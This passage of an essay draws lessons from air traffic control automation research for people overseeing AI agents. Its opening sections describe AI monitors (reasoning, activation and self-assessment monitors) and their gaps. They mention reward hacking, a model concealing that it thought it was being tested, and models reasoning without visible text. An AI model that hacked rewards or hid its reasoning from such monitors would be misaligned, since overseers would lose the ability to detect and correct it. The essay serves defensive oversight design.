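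*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, found that monitors that could read this reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warned that monitoring reasoning already missed some misbehaviour and might be fragile.

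*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An overseer who relies on written reasoning may therefore see less of how a newer model reached its decision.

Other monitors read the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a detector for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Such a detector looks for a pattern its designers have already identified.

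A broader approach translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The team used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

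The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't separately reward a description for being true or easy to understand. A fluent description could therefore be misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods for this reason, but an overseer with two minutes for an alert can't run such checks.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that translation tools like these are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are best used as an additional source of alerts, alongside monitors that read actions and written reasoning.

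### How well the monitors work

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor already in use. After each response, Anthropic's software asks Claude to assess whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

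By Bayes' theorem, if 1 conversation in 100 is harmful, about 44% of these flags would be correct. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% would be. Reviewers therefore need the priority score so they can start with the most serious cases. It works much like the graded alerts that Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed for controllers.

The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not count conversations that both overlook as misses. Because the model assesses its own conversation, a misunderstanding that led to a harmful answer may also affect the assessment. Zhang and colleagues use the method as one layer among several, and have found large-scale misuse with it that their other methods missed. But the figures describe people misusing a chatbot, and a monitor that detects such misuse well may be worse at detecting an agent that exceeds its permissions.

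The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood". *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own models, which makes shared faults more likely. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test whether the monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect a rogue agent, and can themselves be trusted. Checking coverage could have exposed the gaps at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

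Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that some of the uncertainty is permanent. A model computes with numbers, and any translation into language can lose or distort something, whether the model writes the text or a tool extracts it. Monitors that depend on language can therefore never be completely sound. No air traffic alert meets that standard either, and a monitor that catches most problems is still valuable. But Mickens's argument is a strong reason to have limits that work even when the monitor is wrong. Mickens suggests deciding in advance which parts of a system must never be influenced by data from the model, and having ordinary software enforce this. Keeping the invoice agent's account out of the billing database is a simple example.

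## Taking over after a failure: time needed and time available

An alert is useful only if the overseer can still do something about the problem. In 1998 the National Research Council proposed a model of this for air traffic control that compares two lengths of time. Recovery time is how long a person needs to notice a failure, understand it and act effectively. Time available runs from the first sign of the failure to the last moment at which someone can prevent harm. The difference is the safety margin:

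margin = time available − recovery time

If the margin is negative, even the right action comes too late.

### How automation can shrink the margin

Automation can reduce the time available because it lets controllers handle more traffic. Aircraft are then closer together, so they reach each other sooner if the software fails. The controller also has fewer safe options, since turning one aircraft away from a conflict may send it towards a third. In the extreme case, no safe solution exists. The Council did not think this was inevitable, since software that spreads traffic more evenly can raise capacity without packing aircraft more tightly.

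Recovery may also take longer, because a controller who has not been making the decisions may know less about the traffic and be out of practice at handling it. Less familiar routes make this harder. But some automation should shorten recovery. A display that projects each aircraft's path can help a controller quickly understand a situation, and software that takes over routine chores leaves more time for following the traffic.

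The Council drew the two times as curves on one graph, with recovery time rising and available time falling as automation increases. It called the recovery curve plausible but hypothetical, and it had no data to show where the two curves might cross.

The kind of failure matters too. A power cut gives no time to prepare, but everyone notices it. A radar that slowly loses resolution may go unnoticed until much of the time available has gone. An intermittent fault is hard to diagnose because it can disappear when someone checks. Two unrelated faults at once are very rare, which makes them harder to recognise. A fault's severity also depends on conditions, so losing radar at three in the morning is much less dangerous than losing it at rush hour.

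### What a median hides

The Council warned that a model based on median recovery times can lead to very different conclusions from one based on the slowest. In an invented example, controllers' recovery times after a certain failure follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. The median is 60 seconds, about two thirds of recoveries take between 33 and 109 seconds, and one in 20 takes more than 160 seconds. The table shows what happens if automation shortens the time available, lengthens every recovery by half, or does both.

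| Situation | Time available | Median recovery time | Margin at the median | Recoveries that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 180 s | 60 s | 120 s | 3% |
| Denser traffic | 120 s | 60 s | 60 s | 12% |
| Less aware controller | 180 s | 90 s | 90 s | 12% |
| Both | 120 s | 90 s | 30 s | 32% |

In the last row, the typical controller finishes with half a minute to spare, but nearly a third of recoveries come too late. The controller would need just over six minutes for 99% of recoveries to succeed.

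The two middle rows have different margins but the same failure rate, because in both the time available is twice the median recovery time. This ratio is more informative than the margin in seconds when slow people take several times as long as typical ones. The Council noted that general models of workload use such a ratio.

In this example, late recoveries rise from about 3% to 32% of failures, so failures would have to become about nine times rarer to keep the number of late recoveries the same. Good software may well achieve that, so the airspace can still be safer overall even if people are much worse at recovering from failures.

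### NASA's 2008 trial

NASA's 2008 trial tested recovery with simulated traffic. Software ran all the traffic at two and three times normal density, and the experimenters scripted an average of 2.25 short-notice conflicts every half hour. The software resolved over 98% of the routine conflicts. Controllers and software together resolved about 75% of the scripted ones, which left roughly one unresolved every hour.

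The 75% measures how well people and software handled near-term conflicts once they arose. It does not predict how often aircraft would lose separation in service, because NASA chose how many of these conflicts to create. At triple traffic, the 2007 trial produced 90 conflicts in each half-hour run, so even a 98% success rate would leave almost two unresolved per run.

In the 2010 trial, the software detected about 370 conflicts with less than three minutes' warning. All 42 losses of separation came from these conflicts or from ones the software missed, so at most about one in nine late detections ended in a loss. The comparison is rough, but the scripted conflicts of 2008 went wrong more often, perhaps because the experimenters had designed them to be difficult.

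In some of the 2008 cases, the controller and the software turned aircraft in ways that worked against each other. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on, one flying east and the other west. The software turns the eastbound aircraft right and the controller turns the westbound aircraft left, so both turn south. Either turn might have worked if the other aircraft had continued straight, but together they can recreate the conflict. A controller can therefore respond well within the time available and still fail. The Council had recommended looking for situations in which two parties that need to coordinate receive contradictory information. Designers who do this also need to settle whose instruction takes priority, as aviation did for TCAS after Überlingen.

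One aircraft lost its data link, and the controller got no alert. This kind of failure is dangerous because the software can go on calculating good solutions that never reach the aircraft. The controller may notice only when the aircraft fails to turn, and by then little time may be left. A simple safeguard is to have the aircraft acknowledge every instruction and to alert the controller if no acknowledgement arrives within a few seconds. The controller would then learn of the failure sooner, though they would still need as long to respond.

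The controller results come from three people, so they show that these problems can occur but provide almost no information about how much recovery times vary between controllers. The Council's model can't predict anything without that information.

### An experiment on four kinds of help

Sethumadhavan (2009), in *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance*, compared how people respond to a failure after receiving different amounts of help. The experiment used a simple simulator and 72 people who had to be trained to use it, so it tells us more about people in general than about experienced controllers. Wood (2009), in *Less automation better for controllers*, describes the help that each of the four groups received:

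- Colours showed the aircraft's altitudes.
- The software highlighted possible collisions.
- The software recommended ways to avoid them.
- The software resolved them by itself.

When the automation became unreliable, all three groups with more advanced help took significantly longer to detect an upcoming collision than the group with coloured altitudes. Sethumadhavan also froze the simulation at random moments and asked participants to reconstruct the traffic from memory, and the group with coloured altitudes did far better. Sethumadhavan's doctoral dissertation on the experiment, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, reports that lower awareness of altitudes and destinations statistically accounted for the slower detection.

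The likely explanation is that the group with coloured altitudes had been looking for collisions all along. When the automation failed, they kept doing so, while the others had to resume a task that the software had been doing for them. This would also explain why highlighting collisions was enough to slow people down, even though they still decided what to do about each one.

Sethumadhavan expected people to be more careful after experiencing one failure, so ran another scenario in which the automation failed again. The groups with more automation still had a poorer picture of the traffic and took longer to detect the failure, though they may have improved on their own first attempt. A company should therefore not assume that an incident has taught its overseers to respond quickly to the next one. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* became better at finding faults after they saw the results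 of their first three tasks, so detailed feedback may help more than the experience of failure alone.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers call the general claim the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It holds that more automation improves performance and reduces workload as long as the software works, but makes performance worse when the software fails. In 2020 Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defended this claim, which they base on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

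The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether performance followed the same order. A score of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The scores also reflect only the direction of the differences, not their size, so a designer cannot use them to estimate how many seconds an extra level of automation would add to recovery time.

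Problems after a failure were most likely when software went from analysing information to choosing an action, which supports the Council's advice to keep a person involved in uncertain decisions. Sethumadhavan's results suggest that the problems start at a lower level of automation, when software goes from presenting information to analysing it. Both findings could be right. Detecting a collision is a task of analysis, so software that analyses information would interfere with it. Software that chooses actions would interfere more with deciding what to do.

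Most of the 18 experiments used students and fairly simple tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the claim with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures with different amounts of automation. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness rose with more automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

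Wickens and colleagues welcomed a study of real operators but raised five objections:

- The failure was in the wrong place. A valve in the plant failed to close, while the software that helped the crews with their procedures continued to work.
- The awareness test asked operators which measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings indicated that more automation left them more out of touch with the process.
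- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference in how well crews handled the failure.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether a gain in normal operation came with a loss after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that their sceptical conclusions still stood. In an earlier exchange, they had argued more generally that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that experimental data are of limited use for predicting how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

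The objection about the valve is the most important. If software that helps a crew deal with faults keeps working, then unsurprisingly, more of it does no harm when a fault occurs. Losing the software itself is a different event, but the two are harder to separate in practice because, as the National Research Council noted, automation can also fail when something it depends on fails. The aircraft without a data link in 2008 is a case in between, since the software may have been working perfectly but could not reach the aircraft.

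The dispute leaves the lumberjack effect well supported for novices in simple simulations but uncertain for experts in real control rooms. Expertise does not remove the risk altogether. Metzger and Parasuraman found that experienced controllers were better at detecting one conflict without an aid than with an inaccurate one. But their experiment only compared an aid with no aid, so it cannot show whether each further step in automation makes recovery harder. A better test would remove the support software without warning while expert crews worked at several levels of automation, and time their recovery.

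The nuclear study is most relevant to AI agents when the agent is working properly and something else breaks. For example, a capable agent may well help a programmer deal with a failed payment service. The lumberjack effect applies when the agent itself fails. Many people who oversee agents have had little training for the job, so they are closer to Sethumadhavan's participants than to licensed nuclear crews.

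### What taking over from an AI agent involves

Stopping an agent is usually the quickest part of taking over from it. Suppose the invoice agent is converting 10,000 customer records to a new tax format, and after 6,000 the programmer realises it has misread a rule and stops it. The company now has 6,000 incorrectly converted records and 4,000 in the old format, and the billing program may not be able to read both. Before repairing anything, the programmer has to find out which records have changed and whether other programs have already used them.

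A stop can also be incomplete. If the agent has started a script on another computer or scheduled a job for midnight, closing the agent's window may not stop the script or cancel the job. A reliable stop has to end the programs that the agent started, cancel its scheduled jobs and withdraw its access to other systems.

Engineers can make stopping safer by dividing the work into units that either finish completely or have no effect. Databases have long supported such units, called transactions. If the conversion handled each customer in one transaction, a stop could not leave any customer's record half changed. It could still leave some customers converted and others not, so the agent should also record its progress in a form that the programmer can read quickly.

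Understanding the situation can take much longer than stopping the agent. The log from the trivia question that Passi and Singh cite would take half an hour to read. The agent may also be relying on outdated information. The Council describes an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in 1994 after a simulated engine failure. The autopilot had calculated how to level off using the conditions when its level-off mode began, and it continued as though both engines were still at full power. An invoice agent could make a similar mistake if it read the tax rates at the start of a run and someone updated them an hour later. Each step would look sensible to a programmer who did not know which rates the agent was using.

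An agent keeps acting until the overseer stops it. If it takes a step every five seconds and the overseer needs three minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent takes 36 more steps. Ten agents with the same fault would take 360. If a pause would cause little disruption, it therefore makes sense to pause the agent as soon as something looks odd, even if the overseer does not yet understand the problem.

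There is little direct evidence on how well people correct an agent partway through a task. *Looks Fine to Me* provides indirect evidence, although its participants took over only after the agent had finished. They fixed 28 of the 32 silent defects they recognised (88%), so the main obstacle was noticing defects rather than repairing them. But the programs were small and not yet in use, so participants did not have to deal with half-converted records or misled customers.

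The break-in at Hugging Face shows that plenty of time does not guarantee a recovery. Staff had an alert weeks earlier but misjudged how serious it was. In the Council's model, the recovery failed at the stage of understanding.

Few companies know how long their overseers would need to take over, but they can use a method from nuclear safety that the Council describes. Analysts who did not know the true rate of human error repeated their calculations with a range of assumed rates to find the situations in which the rate made a big difference. A company can do the same with recovery times, as in this illustration.

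| What the agent does | Time available | Overseer needs 1 minute | Overseer needs 10 minutes | Overseer is away for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits code that goes into use in three days | 3 days | In time | In time | In time |
| Changes billing records two hours before the nightly invoice run | 2 hours | In time | In time | Too late |
| Emails 6,000 invoices at 20 a second | 5 minutes until the last one | 1,200 already sent | All sent | All sent |
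| Makes an irrevocable instant payment | Almost none | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The company can leave the first action to an overseer without knowing much about how fast that person is. For the second, it mainly needs to know whether someone is on duty. A faster overseer would reduce but not prevent the damage from the third, and would make no difference to the fourth.

### Actions that leave no time to take over

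If an action is complete and can no longer be recalled before even a quick person could respond, there is effectively no time to take over. Watching more closely does not help, so the company has to prevent the action, make it smaller, or arrange a way to undo it.

Limits set beforehand, such as a maximum payment, work whether or not anyone is watching. But someone has to think of a particular mistake before they can set a limit on it. The Council doubted that any reliability analyst would have predicted that a construction worker with a digger would cut the power to New York's approach control centre. A cap on the agent's total daily spending is more robust, because it limits the loss from mistakes that nobody predicted.

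Staged execution means doing a small part of the job, checking the result, then continuing. The company could send 50 invoices, wait a day, send 500 and wait again before sending the rest. If someone checks the first batch during the wait, a mistake that affects every invoice would reach 50 customers instead of 6,000.

The first batch may not reveal a rarer mistake. If the agent gets the tax wrong only for the 1% of customers who pay a reduced rate, a random batch of 50 has only a 39% chance of including one of them. A random batch of 500 would almost certainly include some, but probably only about five, which a reviewer could easily miss. It would be better to choose the first 50 to cover every tax rate and type of customer, which also takes less work than checking a larger random batch.

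The third possibility is to reverse the agent's changes. The company can save a copy of the billing database before the agent changes it, then restore the copy if something goes wrong. Restoring it removes any correct changes people have made since, so the company needs a record of those. The copy should be somewhere the agent cannot delete or overwrite it, and someone should practise restoring it before the company needs it.

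If a company delays an action that can't be undone, the overseer may have time to cancel it. An email is hard to take back once sent, but the mail server can hold the agent's messages for 30 minutes. If the overseer's median recovery time is 10 minutes, with the same spread as in the earlier example, about 97% of recoveries would come in time. That assumes something prompts the overseer to look, because otherwise the invoices still go out, half an hour later.

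Restoring the database also has a deadline, which is when other people start to rely on the agent's results. Restoring it corrects the company's records but doesn't undo the effects of wrong invoices that customers have already paid or entered in their tax returns. The agent may have finished its work long before that deadline.

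## Keeping the overseer involved and in practice

Limits, staged execution and backups deal with actions that leave the overseer no time to take over. For other actions, the overseer has to follow what is going on and still be able to do the work. Designers have proposed several ways to help people do both, and NASA tested some of them in the 2010s.

### Carrying out the suggestion by hand

The mildest remedy is the National Research Council's advice that controllers carry out the software's suggestions by hand, so that they review each one. This takes a little more time for each instruction, which adds up in heavy traffic.

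None of NASA's trials tested this remedy on its own. The semi-automated runs of the 2007 trial came closest. Claudatos (2018) reviews that trial in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* and notes that retired controllers used the algorithm nearly every time they could. They may have reviewed each solution and found it good, or they may have stopped reviewing, and the usage figures would be the same in either case.

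Claudatos also describes a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch that did examine how much people checked the automation. Participants supervised a simulated life support system and diagnosed its faults with different amounts of automated help. Those with the most help performed better while the automation worked, but they spent the least time verifying it, and their workload rose most sharply when they had to return to manual control.

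A person can type an instruction without much thought, so in a stronger version they work out their own answer before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. For example, the programmer could calculate the correct tax on three sample invoices before opening the invoice agent's tax fix. That takes a few minutes and gives the programmer something to compare the agent's work with.

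### Leaving detection with the person who resolves conflicts

A controller who has been looking for conflicts already knows something about the aircraft involved when one appears. If software does the looking, the controller may know nothing about them. NASA tested this in May 2015 with eight retired controllers averaging about 25 years' experience. Each worked one simulated high-altitude sector alone, with traffic peaking at 18 or 22 aircraft.

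In one condition, controllers found and resolved conflicts as usual, pressing keys whenever they noticed one. In the other, the screen hid all the traffic until software detected a conflict. The screen then showed all the traffic, with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted, and went blank again once the conflict was gone.

*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) pooled runs of 20 and 60 minutes and found that controllers more often acted within 30 seconds when they had detected the conflict themselves. This advantage almost disappeared in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues), which looked only at the 60-minute runs.

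| Measure | Software detects | Controller detects |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction within 30 seconds, all runs | 49% | 59% |
| Instruction within 30 seconds, 60-minute runs | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to instruction, 60-minute runs | 45 s | 68 s |
| Questions about the traffic answered correctly, 60-minute runs | 72% | 76% |
| Time to answer those questions, 60-minute runs | 7.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Workload rating from 1 to 6, 60-minute runs | 1.9 | 2.8 |

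In the longer runs, controllers who did their own detection were slower on average, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.088). The difference in correct answers was not significant either. The one-second difference in answering time was significant, but the researchers doubt that it means much. They suggest that an hour of fully manual work was tiring.

Response time was also a doubtful measure of how well controllers resolved conflicts. Screen recordings showed that controllers who had found a conflict themselves sometimes deliberately waited so that the solution would fit a larger plan. Controllers with the hidden display had a reason to choose quick, crude solutions, because the screen went blank once they turned an aircraft, and they could not see when to turn it back unless they switched the display on by hand. Other flaws favoured the controllers who did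 their own detection. They would appear to have responded faster if they pressed the keys late, while those with the hidden display first had to untangle overlapping labels.

*Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) cites the second paper as showing that automating detection alone reduces situation awareness. The second paper gives this popular claim only weak support. Its data show slightly slower answers and no significant loss of accuracy, even though NASA hid the entire sector, which no real control room would do.

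The hidden display is closer to the experience of someone overseeing an AI agent, who may see nothing of a run until an approval request appears. Taking comfort from the 45 seconds would be risky, however, because the controllers were experts at a familiar kind of problem and the software had already shown them which two aircraft to look at.

### Taking routine work away

Staying involved takes attention, so another approach is to automate work that teaches the person little and leave the important task to them. Claudatos tested this with data from a related NASA trial in March 2015, in which eight retired controllers looked for conflicts but did not resolve them. In half of the one-hour runs Claudatos analysed, the controllers also handled routine work, and in the other half software did it. This work included accepting aircraft from other sectors and telling pilots which radio frequency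 to use next.

| Traffic | Routine work | Conflicts missed | Average warning before loss of separation | Workload (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Controller | 5% | 247 s | 3.03 |
| Current | Software | 3% | 259 s | 2.81 |
| 20% higher | Controller | 11% | 304 s | 3.57 |
| 20% higher | Software | 4% | 286 s | 3.21 |

The fall in missed conflicts from 11% to 4% is the most encouraging result, but with about 11 conflicts per run, that means roughly ten misses against four, and Claudatos did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Automating routine work did not significantly affect how early controllers noticed conflicts, and its effect on workload was just short of significance.

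In lighter traffic, controllers on average noticed conflicts slightly earlier when routine tasks were automated, so there is little sign that routine work kept them alert. This doesn't support Claudatos's warning that such automation may be disruptive in light traffic because controllers could have too little to do. A company could reasonably let software collect the files a reviewer needs, or confirm that an agent's code runs, so the reviewer can focus on whether the tax it calculates is right.

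### Letting users set the degree of automation

The Council thought adjustable automation could keep workload steady, reduce complacency and preserve manual skill. In August 2012, in the last part of a larger simulation, NASA added the kind of off switch that participants in 2010 had wanted. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) describes the results.

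Five FAA managers who still held radar certificates each worked one high-altitude sector around Cleveland, in six 40-minute runs with about twice the usual traffic. The software could act alone within wider limits than in 2010. But it showed conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and didn't send a solution until eight minutes remained, so controllers often had time to act first. They could also type a two-letter command that blocked the software from sending solutions to an aircraft until they removed the block or handed the aircraft on.

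The software sent 288 of the 558 instructions about detected conflicts, just over half, without controller involvement. In 2010 the share was about 85%, though the two analyses sorted instructions differently. Controllers barred the software from an aircraft 100 times, for just under two minutes on average, and in 87% of cases they barred it from both aircraft in the conflict.

The five controllers used the same software in very different ways. The controller in sector 38 often acted before the software had started on a conflict, and used the bar most. This controller distrusted some of the software's solutions, and particularly disliked its last-minute turns when stopping a climb would have been simpler. The controller in sector 49 mostly let the software work, and never rated workload above 2 out of 6. The controller in sector 59 said that "the hardest part will be to keep the controllers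 engaged".

Only two losses of separation occurred. Cabrall and colleagues attribute one to a pseudo-pilot who did not follow an instruction and the other to a mistake in the traffic scenario. The 2010 rate would have produced about nine in the same number of sector-hours. The bar may explain some of the difference, but the 2010 controllers also had to handle storms, arrival schedules and, at times, more than twice as many aircraft in a sector.

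The trial shows that a design can accommodate both styles in ordinary traffic, but it can't show which style is safer. Each controller stayed in one sector, so the sector may explain part of the difference between them. Sector 49, for instance, gave its controller more time and space and had few climbing or descending aircraft. NASA also did not systematically test irregular events, where a more active controller should have an advantage.

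Even with adjustable automation, the people who choose the least involvement will get the least practice. A company that lets programmers decide how often an agent asks for approval should expect some to choose "never", and may need to set a minimum frequency.

### Giving whole flights to software

The remedies so far divide each conflict into tasks. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, want to divide the traffic by flight instead. Software would handle some flights entirely, starting with simple ones, and the controller would handle the others entirely. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that dividing the work by task may be the wrong approach because the controller and the software then have to work one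 after the other.

This should be good for skill, since the controller continues to detect conflicts, choose solutions and send instructions. It also creates what the 2022 paper calls mixed conflicts, between one aircraft under the controller and another under the software. The paper considers three ways to handle them:

- The controller solves the conflict, or hands the second aircraft to the software as well.
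- The software proposes a solution, which the controller can accept or reject.
- The software steers its own aircraft out of the way. This spares the controller the work but can produce a poor route, because only one of the two aircraft may move.

Mixed conflicts are difficult because controllers tend to forget the flights they have handed over. The researchers expected controllers to need extra time to look up such a flight before they could solve a conflict involving it. They based this on earlier research and on watching two controllers work for two hours each, and they planned an experiment to measure the extra time.

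In an earlier experiment, six professional controllers trusted the software but mostly ignored its suggestions about which flights to hand over, according to *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021). They put most flights on a direct path clear of other traffic and then gave them to the software. They kept the flights that needed a change of level or an unusual route.

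This division was sensible in one respect, because NASA's software had made its worst predictions for climbing and descending aircraft. But it left controllers with only a small part of the traffic. If the software failed, they would suddenly have to manage many flights they had stopped thinking about. They would have practised every part of the job, but not with that much traffic.

The same idea suits programming, where a company can give some bugs to an agent and others to people. Mixed conflicts would occur there too. For example, the agent might change how the program rounds tax while a programmer changes how it adds up the invoice. Version control software, which tracks edits, flags changes to the same lines. It won't detect two changes in different files that each work alone but together produce a wrong total, so someone has to test the combination.

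### Skills that fade and skills nobody practised

An overseer who follows everything may still have lost the ability to step in. The Council concluded that people who leave most of their tasks to automation eventually risk losing the manual skills involved, and will then react more slowly in an emergency when those skills are needed. It recommended regular training in those skills and in any others an emergency would require.

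After a series of computer failures in 1995, staff from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, visited five en route centres and interviewed more than 50 controllers. The NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Equipment Outages* (1996) concluded that many of these controllers were not proficient with the most basic mode of their backup radar system. In that mode, they had no conflict alerts or automatic flight plan processing, and had to type in much of the information about each aircraft while still talking to pilots.

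Controllers got real practice with this backup mode only on midnight shifts, when technicians took the main system down for maintenance. They told investigators that when the system failed during the day, they first asked who had worked a midnight shift lately. Controllers who regularly worked those shifts knew the backup best, but even they had gaps in their knowledge. During one planned outage in Washington, a controller who had discovered by accident that a distance-measuring tool still worked showed this to two colleagues.

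These controllers were highly practised at their ordinary work, but that practice did not prepare them for the backup. The NTSB recommended simulator training for all of them, including the switch to the backup and the switch back, and the centres already had equipment that could provide it. Training for the switch back matters because during a failure at the Chicago centre in September 1995, a supervisor told controllers in one sector to return to the main system, which promptly failed again. One controller had to start rebuilding the flight information a second time.

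Medicine provides evidence of people losing skills they already had. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within three months and in experienced specialists.

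The Council's last recommendation on recovery was to design systems so that recovering from a failure does not depend on skills likely to degrade. Chicago had partly followed this principle during an earlier failure in May 1995, when about 450 aircraft were under its control. Managers stopped all departures bound for its airspace, which kept the problem from growing and required no skill with the backup display. No controller reported a loss of separation. But controllers still had to separate the aircraft already in the air, and they considered themselves lucky that the failure came during a lull.

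For the invoice agent, a tested command that restores yesterday's billing database is better under this principle than relying on the programmer to repair 6,000 records by hand. Someone still has to judge whether restoring the database is the right response, and they need to practise making that judgement too.

### Friction, rotation and practice for people who oversee agents

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose many measures to keep the overseers of AI agents capable. They do not test any of these measures, but some have support from other sources.

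Deliberate friction makes the user think before continuing. Besides pre-commitment, it includes questions at critical moments, such as what evidence would change the user's mind. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance, so friction may go unused if a company makes it optional. Adding twenty seconds to each of an agent's 200 steps would also lengthen the run by more than an hour, and by the end the user would probably be answering without thinking. Friction makes more sense at the two or three steps that are hard to reverse.

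Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with the agent and without it. The midnight shifts the NTSB described were a form of unplanned rotation, but they are only weak evidence for the practice because nobody assigned controllers to shifts at random. They also suggest that occasional exposure is not enough, since even controllers who regularly worked those shifts had gaps in their knowledge.

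Regular practice without the agent is the most direct remedy for fading skill. If a programmer fixes every tenth bug alone, the company gives up about a tenth of the time the agent would save. The backup radar example suggests practising the specific skills needed in an emergency. Writing new code by hand is useful, but it won't teach anyone to stop an agent halfway through a job and work out what it has changed.

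Planting errors may be the most useful proposal. The company inserts known faults into the agent's work, checks whether the reviewer finds them, and removes any the reviewer misses before they do harm. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one change out of 200 and the company plants a fault in one out of 50, the reviewer encounters a fault about every 40 changes. Faults are then frequent enough to make careful review worthwhile again, and the company can use the planted ones to measure how often the reviewer catches them.

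Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. A company should be careful about acting on small samples, because a reviewer who normally finds 60% of planted errors will find three or fewer out of ten about one time in 18 by chance. The improvement after feedback in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that the company should also tell reviewers what they missed, but it is unknown whether the benefit lasts for months.

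### When involvement makes results worse

All these remedies rest on the assumption that more human action is an improvement, which may not be true where the software is better than the person. As software improves, more of its outputs are right, so the person has fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce them.

The earlier calculation for the invoice agent counted only the cost of checking. Suppose checking is free, and that a spoiled change does as much harm as a fault that gets through. Involvement then helps only if

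p × d > (1 − p) × s

As before, p is the chance that a change is faulty and d is the chance that the person catches the fault, and here also fixes it. The new term, s, is the chance that the person spoils a correct change. The table again assumes the person catches 40% of faults.

| How often the agent's change is faulty | The person does net harm if they spoil more than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 correct change in 48 |
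| 1 in 200 | 1 correct change in 500 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 correct change in 12,500 |

Few people are reliable enough to meet the last standard. Human involvement sometimes did harm in the air traffic trials. In 2010, for example, controllers' misjudgements or clashes with the software contributed to losses of separation. But in the 2007 trial, retired controllers who had enough time found solutions that delayed flights less than the algorithm's did.

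A company needs to justify each way it involves human overseers by the failures this prevents. People should act where the software is known to be weak, as with climbing aircraft or unusual tax cases. Elsewhere, an overseer who disagrees with the agent could send its work back for a second check instead of editing it, which makes the overseer less likely to spoil good work.

Practice away from live work needs no such justification. A company can load an old copy of the billing database, introduce a fault an agent once made, and ask a programmer to find and repair it. No customer suffers if the programmer gets it wrong, and the company can time the exercise to get a first estimate of how long a real recovery would take.

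## What a trial can show about rare failures

Air traffic trials don't show whether people would notice a real failure, because participants already know that something is wrong. Most trials are also short and involve few people.

NASA's 2010 simulation was one of the longer trials, with three-hour runs chosen to capture the effects of shift changes, boredom and fatigue, which shorter trials leave out. Prevot, Mercer and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, report that 10 of the 42 losses of separation occurred in the first hour of a run, 12 in the second and 20 in the third. Average traffic was about the same in the second and third hours, so it does not explain the rise between them, though with numbers this small, chance might. A one-hour trial would have missed the rise, and three hours is still very different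 from months of watching software that works.

### Failures that people expect

The National Research Council cautioned that participants in a simulation know something unusual could happen, and it called for studies of how to extrapolate from their response times to real operations.

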